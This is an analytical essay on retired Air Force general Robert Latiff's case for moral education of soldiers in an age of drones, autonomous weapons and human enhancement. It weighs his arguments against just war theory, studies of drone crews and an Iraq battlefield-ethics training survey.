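# Robert Latiff on ethics education and the moral agency of soldiers in automated war

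## Latiff's career and the ideas behind his argument

Robert H. Latiff is a retired major general of the United States Air Force. He spent most of his three-decade military career working on weapons, surveillance and warning systems, and has since taught and written about the ethics of such technology at the University of Notre Dame. He argues that soldiers and officers need a firmer moral education because new technology changes how they fight, what they feel while fighting and how much they still decide for themselves. His argument treats soldiers as moral agents, meaning that they can judge an act right or wrong, act on that judgment and answer for it. Soldiers have this capacity even under orders, and much of the dispute over automated weapons concerns what happens to it when part of the judgment is automated.

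### Career

Latiff, the son of a shopkeeper in Appalachia, could afford a private university only because of a military scholarship, Samuel G. Freedman reported in *A General in a Classroom Takes on the Ethics of War* (2014), a profile in The New York Times. At Notre Dame he earned a bachelor's degree in physics in 1971, then a master's in 1973 and a doctorate in 1974, both in materials science. He also trained there with the Reserve Officers' Training Corps and studied Catholic theology and existential philosophy.

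Latiff began his career in the Army. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Major General Robert H. Latiff*, he took an infantry course, spent time at the Nuclear Weapons School in Alabama and led a platoon in West Germany for a year. He stayed in Germany to command a detachment responsible for tactical nuclear weapons, then taught engineering at West Point and moved to the Air Force in 1980.

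From then on he worked mostly on developing and buying large technical systems. At Air Force headquarters in the 1980s he worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era missile defense program. Between 1996 and 1999 he directed the program for Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks vehicles on the ground. He then commanded the Cheyenne Mountain Operations Center in Colorado, which watched for air and missile attacks on North America. In 2002 he went to the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that builds and runs American spy satellites. He first led its advanced research and later served as its chief architect. He retired on November 1, 2006.

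Latiff's official list of postings includes no combat tour. He knows from the inside how the armed forces choose and build weapons, and he once had nuclear weapons in his charge, but he has to rely largely on others to know what killing does to the people who do it. According to his faculty biography at Notre Dame, the Reilly Center's *Robert Latiff*, he went straight from the service to the defense contractor Science Applications International Corporation, as chief technology officer of its space and geospatial intelligence business, and he sat on the boards of several technology companies. He told Freedman that for many years he had shared the usual military view that fighters should get whatever they need with as few obstacles as possible.

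### The protest he did not make

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Latiff supported sending troops to Afghanistan against Al Qaeda. One of his neighbors had died on the first plane to hit the World Trade Center. But as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Freedman writes, Latiff doubted the attack so strongly that he thought of leaving the service. His mentor, a four-star general, advised against it, saying that a protest by a mere brigadier would go unnoticed. Latiff stayed in the service, where he was then running advanced research at the National Reconnaissance Office, and he received his second star that November.

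Latiff had more to regret because he stayed on. He winced at the photographs from Abu Ghraib, the prison near Baghdad where American soldiers abused Iraqi detainees. He reluctantly signed stop-loss orders, which kept soldiers on deployment longer than planned. "I didn't act on my deeply held disgust," he told Freedman, adding that this "still claws at me."

The story appeared in print about eleven years after the event and rests on Latiff's own memory. Freedman does not name the mentor. As Latiff tells it, the advice addressed whether resigning would have any effect, but not whether an officer should keep serving in a war he thinks mistaken. The post *ethics for wars to come*, on the personal blog All in One Boat, welcomed his teaching but expressed unhappiness about his inability to act on his own beliefs in 2003.

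The episode also doesn't quite fit his later argument. No machine interfered with Latiff's judgment, and he had a moral education, having studied theology and philosophy as a student. He seems to have judged clearly enough, but a senior colleague's discouragement was apparently enough to stop him from acting. If that is right, teaching soldiers to reason about war can only be part of what they need.

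### Teaching and writing

In 2010 Latiff went back to Notre Dame and proposed a course. Gerald McKenny, who then directed the university's center for science, technology and values, gave it a home, according to the Reilly Center (2014). Most of what Latiff has published on ethics grew out of that course or followed it:

- 2010: "The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies", an undergraduate philosophy course on new weapons and the rules of war.
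- March 15, 2013: *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches the Robo-Rubicon* (2013), a Wall Street Journal op-ed with Patrick McCloskey, a member of the center's advisory board, against giving machines the decision to kill.
- September 26, 2017: *Future War* (2017), a book on the new weapons and the moral problems they raise.
- Probably 2018: a New York Times op-ed on the ethical soldier, about what technology does to the feelings that restrain people in battle.
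- March 1, 2022: *Future Peace* (2022), a second book, on how reliance on technology may help to bring wars about.
- February 22, 2024: *Technology as a Challenge to Peace*, his reply to critics of the second book, in the philosophy journal Existenz.

The year of the New York Times op-ed is inferred from Heather Zeiger's *Can we trust killer robots and drones to act ethically in future wars?*, a commentary on the website MercatorNet. Zeiger calls the op-ed recent, cites the 2017 book and mentions a new Human Rights Watch report on "killer robots" that came out in August 2018. The 2024 date for Latiff's reply comes from Existenz's note of first publication. The journal placed the reply in an issue dated Spring 2022, but Latiff discusses the war in Gaza and cites a market report from September 2023.

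He also served on a National Research Council committee that studied the ethics of military technology for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and reported in 2014. In September 2025 Notre Dame held a conference in his honor. Patrick Gamez recalled in *"Just Future Wars" Conference Recap* that the course was one of very few of its kind in the country when it began. The University of Colorado's *Major General (Ret) Bob Latiff*, a speaker page for a 2026 event, still lists him as an adjunct at Notre Dame.

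### Just war theory and the law of armed conflict

Latiff sorts his two books by the two halves of just war theory, the tradition of moral principles on when war may be fought and how. *Future Peace* is mostly about jus ad bellum, the justice of going to war. The tradition allows a state to go to war only if it has a just cause (such as defense against attack), a legitimate authority makes the decision, and peaceful means have run out. *Future War* is more about jus in bello, the justice of conduct during the fighting. The two halves match the title of the West Point Center for Oral History's interview with the philosopher Michael Walzer, *When to Fight and How to Fight* (2015). Latiff credits the theory to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, though Augustine had laid much of the groundwork some eight centuries earlier.

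Whether a war is just is a separate question from whether it is fought justly. An army defending its country against an invader can still murder prisoners, and the invader's troops can follow every rule. Latiff's concerns involve both questions. His doubts about invading Iraq belong to jus ad bellum, the justice of going to war, while the treatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib belongs to jus in bello, the justice of conduct in war. The stop-loss orders do not fit either category very well because they concern what a state owes its own soldiers.

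Philosophers disagree about how much of this a soldier is responsible for. Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that ordinary soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight as long as they obey the rules, and that the blame for an unjust war falls on the leaders who began it. Jeff McMahan disagreed in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that a soldier who kills for an unjust cause does wrong even if he obeys the rules, though fear or ignorance may excuse him. On Walzer's view, an ethics course for soldiers could concentrate on their conduct, while on McMahan's it would also have to teach them to judge whether the war is just and to consider refusing to fight. An officer who thinks of retiring in protest over an invasion has already accepted some responsibility for judging the war itself.

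The two main principles of jus in bello are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. It does not require equal losses on the two sides or rule out all civilian deaths. No formula converts lives into military advantage, so someone has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

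The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, turns both principles into binding rules. It consists of treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, and customary rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. It applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. The law sets a minimum, so a lawful attack can still seem wrong to the soldier who has to carry it out, and he then has only his own moral judgment to go on.

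### One drone strike

The pilot in Zeiger's commentary flew armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan for Britain's Royal Air Force, from a base in Nevada. Commanders, analysts and legal experts gave him information and advice. He told the monitoring group Drone Wars UK that the last decision was still his, and that a couple of times he had clearance to fire and chose not to.

Suppose a pilot in Nevada is considering a strike in that setting. He has followed a man on video for two hours. Intelligence officers believe the man makes roadside bombs, and he has just gone into a house. The pilot's government has already decided whether to fight in Afghanistan, which is a question of jus ad bellum. The pilot's own decisions fall under jus in bello. He first has to determine whether this is the bomb-maker or a neighbor in similar clothes, which is a matter of distinction. Then a woman and two children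 walk into the courtyard. The man may still be a lawful target, but the pilot must now also judge whether the strike would be proportionate, which depends on what the man's death would achieve. Three civilian deaths might be clearly excessive for killing a lookout, but the judgment is harder if the man is about to plant a bomb in a market. If he is likely to drive off alone within the hour, the pilot has a strong reason to wait.

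According to *Virtues and Rules in War*, a philosophical article on technologies that sharply reduce the risk to soldiers, what is permissible or proportionate in the thick of battle may not be for a remote pilot thousands of miles away. An infantryman under fire from a house might have to shoot at once to save his life, whereas a pilot in Nevada can let the attacker go without risking his own.

Suppose the commander clears the strike and a lawyer agrees, but the pilot looks at the courtyard, thinks the attack is wrong and holds his fire. He exercises full moral agency because he makes a judgment, acts on it and will have to explain himself to his commander. If he had fired against his own judgment, he would still have been a moral agent, and he would have been accountable for that choice.

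So far the pilot is in the loop, meaning that no weapon fires until a person approves the attack. If software on the drone instead picks out the man and fires in thirty seconds unless the pilot stops it, the pilot is on the loop, as a supervisor. If a commander sends out a drone with a description of its target and no link back to its operators, people are out of the loop. That drone is an autonomous weapon in the strictest sense, because once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

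Moving a pilot from "in the loop" to "on the loop" reverses what happens when he hesitates. A pilot in the loop who is unsure and does nothing spares the family in the courtyard, but if he is on the loop, where the strike goes ahead unless he stops it, doing nothing lets them die. To save them, he has to notice the children, distrust the software and act, all within half a minute.

McCloskey (2020), in *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*, wrote that military language had already shifted from soldiers being "in" the loop to being "on" it. He expected technology to push them out of the loop before long, because no human mind can process data as fast as a computer. He pointed out that American aircraft controlled the sky over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, so officers and lawyers had time to confer before anyone fired. He did not expect them to have that time in a war with Russia or China.

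## How technology affects a soldier's moral judgment

In his New York Times op-ed "Rebooting the Ethical Soldier", Latiff worries that soldiers who fight through machines will lose some of the feelings that used to restrain them. For example, a supervisor who has thirty seconds to stop a drone strike needs time to think, but he also has to care enough about the people in the courtyard to overrule the machine.

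### The argument of the op-ed

As Zeiger quotes and summarizes it on MercatorNet, the argument has roughly four steps:

1. Battle stirs up feelings such as fear, remorse and empathy, which restrain soldiers and guide their moral judgment.
2. Armed drones, autonomous weapons and changes to soldiers themselves can weaken these feelings, above all by keeping soldiers away from the battlefield.
3. Soldiers who use these tools still face moral decisions, some of them in a split second.
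4. They therefore need deliberate moral preparation before they fight.

Latiff writes that battle stirs up "courage, fear, cruelty, remorse, altruism, guilt, sacrifice, and empathy". His argument relies on such feelings to restrain soldiers, but cruelty does not, and fear may make a soldier shoot too soon. He also assumes, without saying so, that teaching can provide some of the restraint the feelings did. He cites an Army chaplain's testimony in support of such training. Someone could accept his account of these feelings and conclude instead that armies should restrict the technology. Latiff also wants limits, since he holds that a human being should always make the decision to kill.

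Latiff probably wrote the op-ed alone. Zeiger's commentary names only him and suggests 2018 as the year. Some references, probably wrongly, date the op-ed to 2016 and credit McCloskey as co-author. The confusion may come from the op-ed that Latiff and McCloskey wrote together for The Wall Street Journal in 2013.

### The soldiers in *Future War*

Latiff had already imagined such soldiers in the fictional scenes that open his book's sections. Walker D. Mills, a Marine Corps officer who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Future War*, describes two of these scenes. In one, a young soldier has to follow orders from a robot squad leader. In the other, a soldier injects a powerful drug to forget disturbing moments of combat.

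The scenes raise different problems. The soldier commanded by the robot can still tell right from wrong, but he cannot shame his commander or bring it before a court-martial. The soldier with the syringe may have judged well when he fired, but he loses the remorse that might have made him realize he had done wrong and hesitate the next time.

Latiff fears that soldiers who no longer fear death will be more willing to act unethically, and that their leaders will be more willing to go to war. Captain Sean Thompson, who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, admired Latiff's grasp of technology and his discussion of just war theory, but found that the last two chapters, on the failings of politicians, the media and the military, "border on diatribe". Mills thought the opening chapters lacked detail and the proposals offered too little practical policy. He also thought hypersonic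 missiles were more relevant in the near term than the biologically modified soldiers Latiff repeatedly discusses.

That last objection is only partly right. Enhanced soldiers may well be the most speculative part of the book, but a very fast missile leaves a commander less time to decide, which is one of Latiff's worries. Neither reviewer disputes the claim that technology weakens restraint, so the evidence for it has to come from other sources.

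### Distance

Distance could weaken a soldier's judgment in two ways. A soldier out of danger doesn't fear for his own life, and a soldier who never meets his target may feel little empathy for the target. The loss of empathy is the more serious worry. Losing the fear isn't obviously bad, since fear for one's life is a common reason to shoot first.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s suggest that people find it easier to hurt someone they cannot see. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65 percent of volunteers went to the highest level. The figure fell to 40 percent when the victim was in the same room and to 30 percent when volunteers had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. However, the volunteers were civilians obeying a scientist, and the experiment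 lasted under an hour.

A drone crew, however, can watch a man for hours from thousands of miles away, while a bomber crew over Germany in 1944 saw almost nothing of the people directly below. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) places military AI in a long line of technologies, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision weapons, that have separated those who use force from those who suffer it. It calls much of the present anxiety misplaced. This history shows that the problem is old, but not that earlier generations solved it, and the bombing of cities is reason to doubt that they did.

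The British Reaper pilot in Zeiger's commentary rejected the idea that he had a "Play Station mentality". Much of the information reached him in the same form as in a cockpit, and once he was flying, he said, his mind told him "I am in this aircraft". He twice declined to fire although he had clearance, so he was evidently still making his own decisions. But he thought the work could feel unreal to someone who had never sat in an aircraft and come under fire, which gives Latiff some support.

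If the pilot is right, his restraint may have depended on experience that the next generation of drone pilots will not have. Zeiger compares them to teenagers who socialize through their phones and, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, have trouble empathizing. The comparison is loose, because a trained pilot watching a house isn't much like a teenager sending messages. The pilot's testimony is also limited, because he is one man describing his own conduct under a false name.

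Larger studies have examined the mental health of drone crews. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013), in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force*, compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for age, deployments and other differences, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators. They found clinically significant post-traumatic stress symptoms in 4.3 percent of operators, compared with 10 to 18 percent of troops returning from deployment.

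So distance seems to give some protection without making the work painless. Neither study measured moral injury, which is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs. A diagnosis made months later also cannot show whether the operator's feelings restrained him at the time, because someone can fire too readily and suffer for it afterwards.

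Operators who work with autonomous weapons may even feel too responsible. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on teams of people and machines, describes people as "enmeshed" with the machines and exposed to moral injury in new ways, rather than shielded from the psychological burden or simply distanced from the deaths. AI and Faith credits this idea to Jonathan Alexander, a Navy chaplain with combat experience, and explains that operators can feel deeply responsible for outcomes they cannot directly control. More empathy would not help these operators, who still have a conscience but have lost much of their power to act on it.

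### Speed

Having to act quickly affects a soldier's reflection more than his feelings. When soldiers have time to consider a killing, Wead (2015) wrote in the Army journal Military Review, they usually weigh their idea of virtue, the rules they know and the likely consequences. But the average soldier, even if he understands this process in theory, has not made it a habit, so he cannot rely on it when he must act at once. The Army ethicist Peter Kilner raised a related danger in 2002. In *Integrity, Disobedience, and Integrating my Professional Identity (a true story)*, he recalls that The New York Times Magazine summed up his essay as a warning that reflex-quick killing can be "a psychological time bomb". A soldier who has trained himself to shoot by reflex may start to ask whether he was right only after he comes home.

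Automation can make this much worse. McCloskey asks how an operator is supposed to make decisions to kill for several drones, or even dozens, at once. If thirty drones each needed one decision a minute, a single operator would have two seconds for each, so he could hardly check a courtyard for children before pressing the button.

McCloskey himself accepts automatic defenses such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, and the Phalanx gun, which protects American ships and bases, because no human can react fast enough. The people in charge still make a moral decision, but earlier, when they decide where to switch the system on and what it may hit. Deciding in advance works tolerably well for a rocket in flight, but less well for a man in a crowded street, whose status may change between the decision and the attack.

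Commanders under threat have a strong incentive to extend the exception. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* describes a growing tendency to treat speed as necessary for survival instead of as something to trade off against control, and warns that armies may field systems before they understand their limits. Besides the tempo of battle, Latiff is also troubled by how quickly armed forces adopt weapons that few people understand. A crew with a new system has had little chance to learn when to distrust it, and may have only seconds to make that judgment.

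Automation may also weaken soldiers' moral judgment over time. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor warns that autonomous systems could lead to a "moral deskilling" of the military. On this view, moral judgment is a skill learned through practice, like flying or treating wounds. A lieutenant who has spent years approving a machine's choices would have made few of his own and might judge badly when the machine fails. This prediction is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing, over years, units that rely on automation with units that do not.

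Distance from the fighting may make a remote pilot feel less than an infantryman, but it can also give him far more time to think. An infantryman in an ambush has all the feelings Latiff wants to preserve but no time to examine them. Latiff's argument is strongest for a soldier who supervises a fast autonomous weapon from a distant base, because he may have neither the feelings nor the time.

### Enhancement

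Human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or biological changes to raise a soldier's abilities above normal, could affect judgment by dulling fear before a soldier acts or remorse afterwards. The memory-erasing injection Latiff describes is still fictional. Doctors have tried using propranolol, a common heart drug, to soften traumatic memories, but the results have been mixed and the drug does not erase the memory of an event.

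Stimulants are a better test because armed forces already use them. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian troops training near Kandahar and killed four. He and his flight leader had taken amphetamines that the Air Force issued against fatigue. Their lawyers argued that the pills had impaired their judgment, while the Air Force said they were safe. The case doesn't show whether the pills impaired the pilot's judgment, since exhaustion can also do that and nobody knows what he would have done without the drug.

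The Australian Army Research Centre's *Soldier Enhancement* argues the opposite, that a soldier who can stay alert for longer may be able to make better decisions. This seems right about alertness, since a drug that keeps a sentry awake at four in the morning might save the life of a farmer walking toward the gate. Latiff's objection holds against enhancements that suppress moral feeling, such as a drug that took away the sentry's regret at shooting the farmer, but it has much less force against those that improve sleep, sight or attention.

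The effect of electronic displays on moral judgment is less clear. Digital Watch's *The AI soldier and the ethics of war* describes soldiers with three-dimensional displays that give them a god's-eye view of combat, and compares the effect to a first-person shooter game. Such a display could give a soldier on the ground some of the drone operator's detachment, but it could also show him that a person behind a wall is carrying a child.

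### Fear, anger and the case for robots

Soldiers' feelings may themselves lead to abuse. The US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006, and about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report doing so as those with low levels. The survey relied on self-reports and could not prove that anger caused the abuse, but its findings fit the familiar pattern of soldiers taking revenge after a friend's death.

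Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, bases his case for armed robots on such failings. Ferguson (2025) quotes his view that robots could behave "more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers". A robot feels no anger, fatigue or hunger. It has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when in doubt, where a soldier might have to shoot in self-defense. Arkin proposed software that blocks the weapon unless the attack satisfies all the legal rules and rules of engagement programmed into it. *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), which he wrote with Patrick Ulam, adds a numerical stand-in for guilt. The number rises when an attack does more harm than the system predicted, and past a certain level the robot can no longer use some of its weapons.

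The United States now funds work based on the hope that machines will make fewer mistakes. Its ASIMOV program aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military tasks and the readiness of autonomous systems to perform them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (August 2026).

McCloskey replies to Arkin that a robot's actions are "a matter of programming, not moral agency", however intelligent it appears. The machine Arkin describes can follow a rule against shooting civilians, but it does not judge that shooting them is wrong, and nobody can hold it accountable. This is persuasive about agency, but it does not refute Arkin, whose argument is about how many people are wrongly killed. The family in the courtyard would presumably choose a robot that spared them over a moral agent who did not. McCloskey also makes the practical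 objection that an enemy could defeat a robot's facial recognition with masks, or put masks on children, though better engineering might overcome this.

*Crimes of Dispassion* answers Arkin more directly by denying that calm killing is safer. The article compares autonomous weapons with historical episodes of systematic violence. It argues that treating everyone involved as part of a technical process encourages people to devalue the targets and weakens the moral agency of those who apply the force. Some massacres were organized by officials following a procedure, not committed by soldiers in anger. Even if a robot follows its rules faithfully, its conduct depends on how good the rules are and on the people who write them.

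Elke Schwarz goes further in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2026). Schwarz would ask whether present choices are leading toward a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons legally compliant. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that the major powers were never going to accept a ban and that the popular demand for "meaningful human control" is muddled, so anyone who cares about justice in war should work on practical rules for the weapons.

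Latiff's claim about feelings therefore needs amending. Empathy and remorse often restrain soldiers, but anger and fear often weaken that restraint, and a soldier in combat may feel all of them within a minute. This makes the case for moral education stronger and less dependent on technology. Because battlefield feelings are unreliable guides, the infantryman who experiences them needs special preparation as much as the drone pilot who is cut off from them.

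### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake made by soldiers who were in the fight themselves, not removed from it by technology. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

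Ramos was close to the fighting, in danger himself and responsible for men he knew. He had every reason to feel the fear and concern that Latiff values, but they did not prevent the mistake. He also does not seem to have lacked moral education or good intentions. He wanted to shoot the enemy and was wrong about where the enemy was. His mistake may have happened because his sources were less independent than they looked, since men who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to take a moving figure for an enemy.

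Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. A child crouching in a ruined street, however, could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he believes it takes human judgment to tell which. He disagrees with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, who he says believe that more data and computing power will let machines match human judgment.

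Ramos's own story is awkward evidence for that position. He was an experienced leader with elite troops, air support and several agreeing sources, yet he still chose the wrong target, so Arkin could as easily cite the episode for the opposing view. Whether machines would make fewer errors in the street may depend on how much they improve. A stronger reason for keeping a person in charge is that a person can take responsibility, as Ramos did when he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Better sensors would not enable a targeting system to do that, though it is harder to say who should answer for an error that a person and a machine make together.

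His proposal that AI should inform and not decide also carries a risk. Joseph Chapa, a philosopher and former Predator pilot, cautions against blind faith in statistical prediction in war in *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*, a 2026 episode of the Prosthetic Gods podcast. A system on that ridge might have detected that the reports conflicted with the Rangers' own positions. But if it had used the same intercepts and sightings and produced the same assessment as the snipers, Ramos would have had one more reason to give the order.

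## Teaching ethics to soldiers, officers and citizens

Latiff wants soldiers to do much of their moral thinking before combat. A platoon leader who has never practiced doubting a machine is unlikely to start during a firefight. Latiff's own main contribution has been a course for undergraduates.

### The Notre Dame course

When Latiff retired in 2006, the United States was three years into the Iraq war and was developing many new weapons, some of which worried him. He recalls in *Researching Ethical Warfare Technology*, a University of Notre Dame profile of him, that he "just picked up the phone one day" and told the Reilly Center about his concerns. The center asked him to help build a course and then to teach parts of it.

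The course counts toward Notre Dame's second philosophy requirement, according to the Reilly Center, so it can attract students with no special interest in war. Others come from the university's programs in technology and international security. Latiff has also taught many future officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force training units on campus. These students matter most to his argument because they may be giving orders within a few years. One of them, Elizabeth Turino, later worked on a nuclear submarine.

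Latiff has taught with academics, including Charles Pence in 2014, then a doctoral candidate in the history and philosophy of science. That year's students read philosophy, history and policy alongside accounts of drones, cyberwarfare, robotics, data mining and soldier enhancement, according to the Reilly Center (2014). The Reilly Center's *Student Presentations from The Ethics of Emerging Weapons Technologies* (2015) also lists research on nuclear, biological and non-lethal weapons.

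Latiff writes that the course examines such technologies using just war theory and the law of armed conflict. For instance, a computer virus raises a problem of distinction if it can spread from a military network to a hospital.

The conference in Latiff's honor took place on September 26, 2025. Its program, the Reilly Center's *Just Future Wars* (2025), lists talks by John R. Emery, Claire Finkelstein and Christian Enemark and a closing address by Latiff. Gamez reported that the speakers' subjects ranged from drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine to responsibility for autonomous weapons. Latiff says that many other universities now have similar courses. That suggests he was right about the demand, though it doesn't show whether graduates of these courses behave any better in war.

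### A strike to discuss in class

Chapa's 2019 essay *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* recounts a strike that would suit such a class. In early 2015, the crew of an American Reaper drone was tracking a senior terrorist facilitator in the hills of northeast Afghanistan. A boy who seemed to be his son was walking with him. The crew waited until the man walked away from a house alone, then killed him with a missile that hurt no one else.

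Students might start with the principle of distinction. A facilitator may move money or recruits without carrying a rifle, so students would have to ask how directly his work contributes to attacks. The case for killing a man who plans an armed group's operations is much stronger than the case for killing a sympathizer who lends it a car.

The crew had time to wait, so firing while the boy was close to his father would have been hard to defend. A teacher could make the case harder by putting father and son in a car that is about to disappear across the border. Students would then have to decide whether killing the man would justify the harm to his son. The teacher could also change the weapon to an autonomous drone. If the drone recognized the man's face but could not tell that the small figure beside him was a child, it might have fired at its first clear view.

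Grief is not part of the legal test of proportionality. After the missile hit, the boy came back and began to put the pieces of his father's body together. The pilot, who had a son of about the same age, asked a colleague to take the controls and left the cockpit. Chapa, who heard the story from another pilot in the squadron, considers the strike both lawful and just.

The pilot behaved about as well as a teacher could hope, and he still couldn't watch. Latiff wants to educate soldiers both to make them behave better and to protect them from moral injury, but an education could achieve one without the other.

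### Evidence on conduct

The best-known test of ethics training in a war zone supports the hope that it improves conduct, with some large qualifications. In late 2007 an American division commander in Iraq ordered training for all his soldiers, after two annual surveys had found similar levels of misconduct. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

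The training lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Senior leaders taught the leaders below them, who taught their subordinates, until the training reached every soldier. Small groups watched clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed them with their own leader, who had a script and was encouraged to bring in situations the unit was facing. One clip shows soldiers enraged at villagers, and another raises the question of whether a child is a combatant.

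The researchers compared anonymous surveys of two random samples from the brigade. In the first, 397 soldiers answered about four months before the training began. In the second, 421 of the 500 soldiers invited answered three to four months after the training.

| Soldiers who said they... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| had damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
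| had insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| had seen a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

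Most of these changes were too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the drop in hitting and kicking. Even after the training, more than a third of the soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

Warner and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison, and they could not track individuals because the surveys were anonymous. They argue that soldiers across Iraq tended to behave worse the longer they stayed, so time alone should have raised the figures. They also found that the later sample had seen at least as much combat as the earlier one.

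That reply doesn't account for timing. The questions about combat covered the whole deployment, while the later questions about conduct covered only the most recent three months. Far fewer Americans were dying in Iraq in spring 2008 than in summer 2007. If the brigade's last months were calmer too, the reduced combat may explain some of the improvement, because combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the researchers' data.

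Another problem is that the study relied on self-reports. The medical news site MDedge reported that Jennifer Leaning and Michael Lappi, who wrote a commentary on the study, praised its design but raised concerns about self-reporting and about soldiers entering and leaving the war zone. Anonymous answers can show what soldiers think their leaders expect and what they are willing to admit, but not how many Iraqis they actually kicked. A soldier who has just discussed the mistreatment of civilians with his sergeant has a new reason to deny it. The training could also make him report more, if it convinced him that damage he once thought necessary was not. Soldiers' reports of what they saw others do are somewhat better evidence, because they don't incriminate the soldier reporting. Complaints from Iraqi families would have been a useful check.

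The result is still encouraging for an hour or so of training. Warner and colleagues credit the discussions with leaders more than the film clips. So the study mostly supports having sergeants and lieutenants talk plainly with their own soldiers about what they are likely to meet that week. It didn't test a semester of philosophy.

### Evidence on moral injury

Latiff bases his claim that ethics protects soldiers themselves on the testimony of an Army chaplain who deployed several times during the Iraq war. Heather Zeiger relays the testimony from *Future War* in a commentary on MercatorNet. Several soldiers in the chaplain's unit had died, many more had been wounded, and their commander was not a strong leader. The chaplain wished that all soldiers understood just war theory, because it gives them "an emotional structure" that softens the damage war does to their souls. They needed to know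 that war has rules and is not merely "murder and mayhem". In the chaplain's experience, describing combat in morally neutral or utilitarian terms made moral injuries worse and harder to treat.

The chaplain knew these soldiers and had watched them suffer, so the testimony deserves some weight. But it includes no comparison with soldiers who had studied just war theory, and weak leadership may explain part of their distress. Studying the theory can also lead soldiers to conclude that they did wrong. A soldier who fired too soon at a checkpoint and killed a family might find it harder to live with the memory once he fully understands the principle of distinction. The same might be true of a soldier who kept every rule but decides years later that the war was unjust.

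Chapa thinks soldiers need moral philosophy even when they have done nothing wrong. He cites Sheila Frankfurt's research on combat veterans, in which 102 people identified an act that had violated their deepest beliefs. For 32 of them, the act was killing an enemy combatant. Chapa thinks telling the Reaper pilot that his target was a "bad guy" would not help him much. The pilot needs to understand whom the strike defended, since no comrade was in danger beside him, and that its purpose was to spare innocent people harm, not to punish the man. He also needs to understand that killing remains bad even when it is justified. Philosophers call this remaining badness a "moral remainder", and Chapa wants soldiers to recognize it as part of their service and not as a personal failing.

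This account is humane and fits the pilot's reaction better than slogans do, but it is an argument, not evidence. Frankfurt's figures show that justified killing can hurt those who do it, but not that philosophy helps them. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to compare soldiers who had studied ethics with similar soldiers who had not, following both groups for years after they came home.

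In *Renewed Moral Ownership*, a paper from the US Army staff college's 2026 ethics symposium, Garlock is less hopeful about what just war theory can do. Soldiers sent to the Mexican border, to American cities or against alleged drug traffickers are told conflicting things about whether their mission is just, and neither they nor the critics have all the facts. Garlock argues that soldiers should start by trusting the lawful authorities about whether to fight, and take full responsibility for how they fight.

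Trust may spare a soldier some needless guilt, but it also makes a real betrayal worse. Garlock himself quotes a Vietnam veteran from the work of Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who coined the term moral injury. The veteran's patrol had killed fishermen and children. His superiors told the men not to worry about it, and medals followed. Latiff could not give that kind of trust in 2003, when he doubted the case for invading Iraq. A private usually knows less than a general, but it's hard to teach soldiers just war theory and then expect them to apply only half of it.

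### Rules, character and practice

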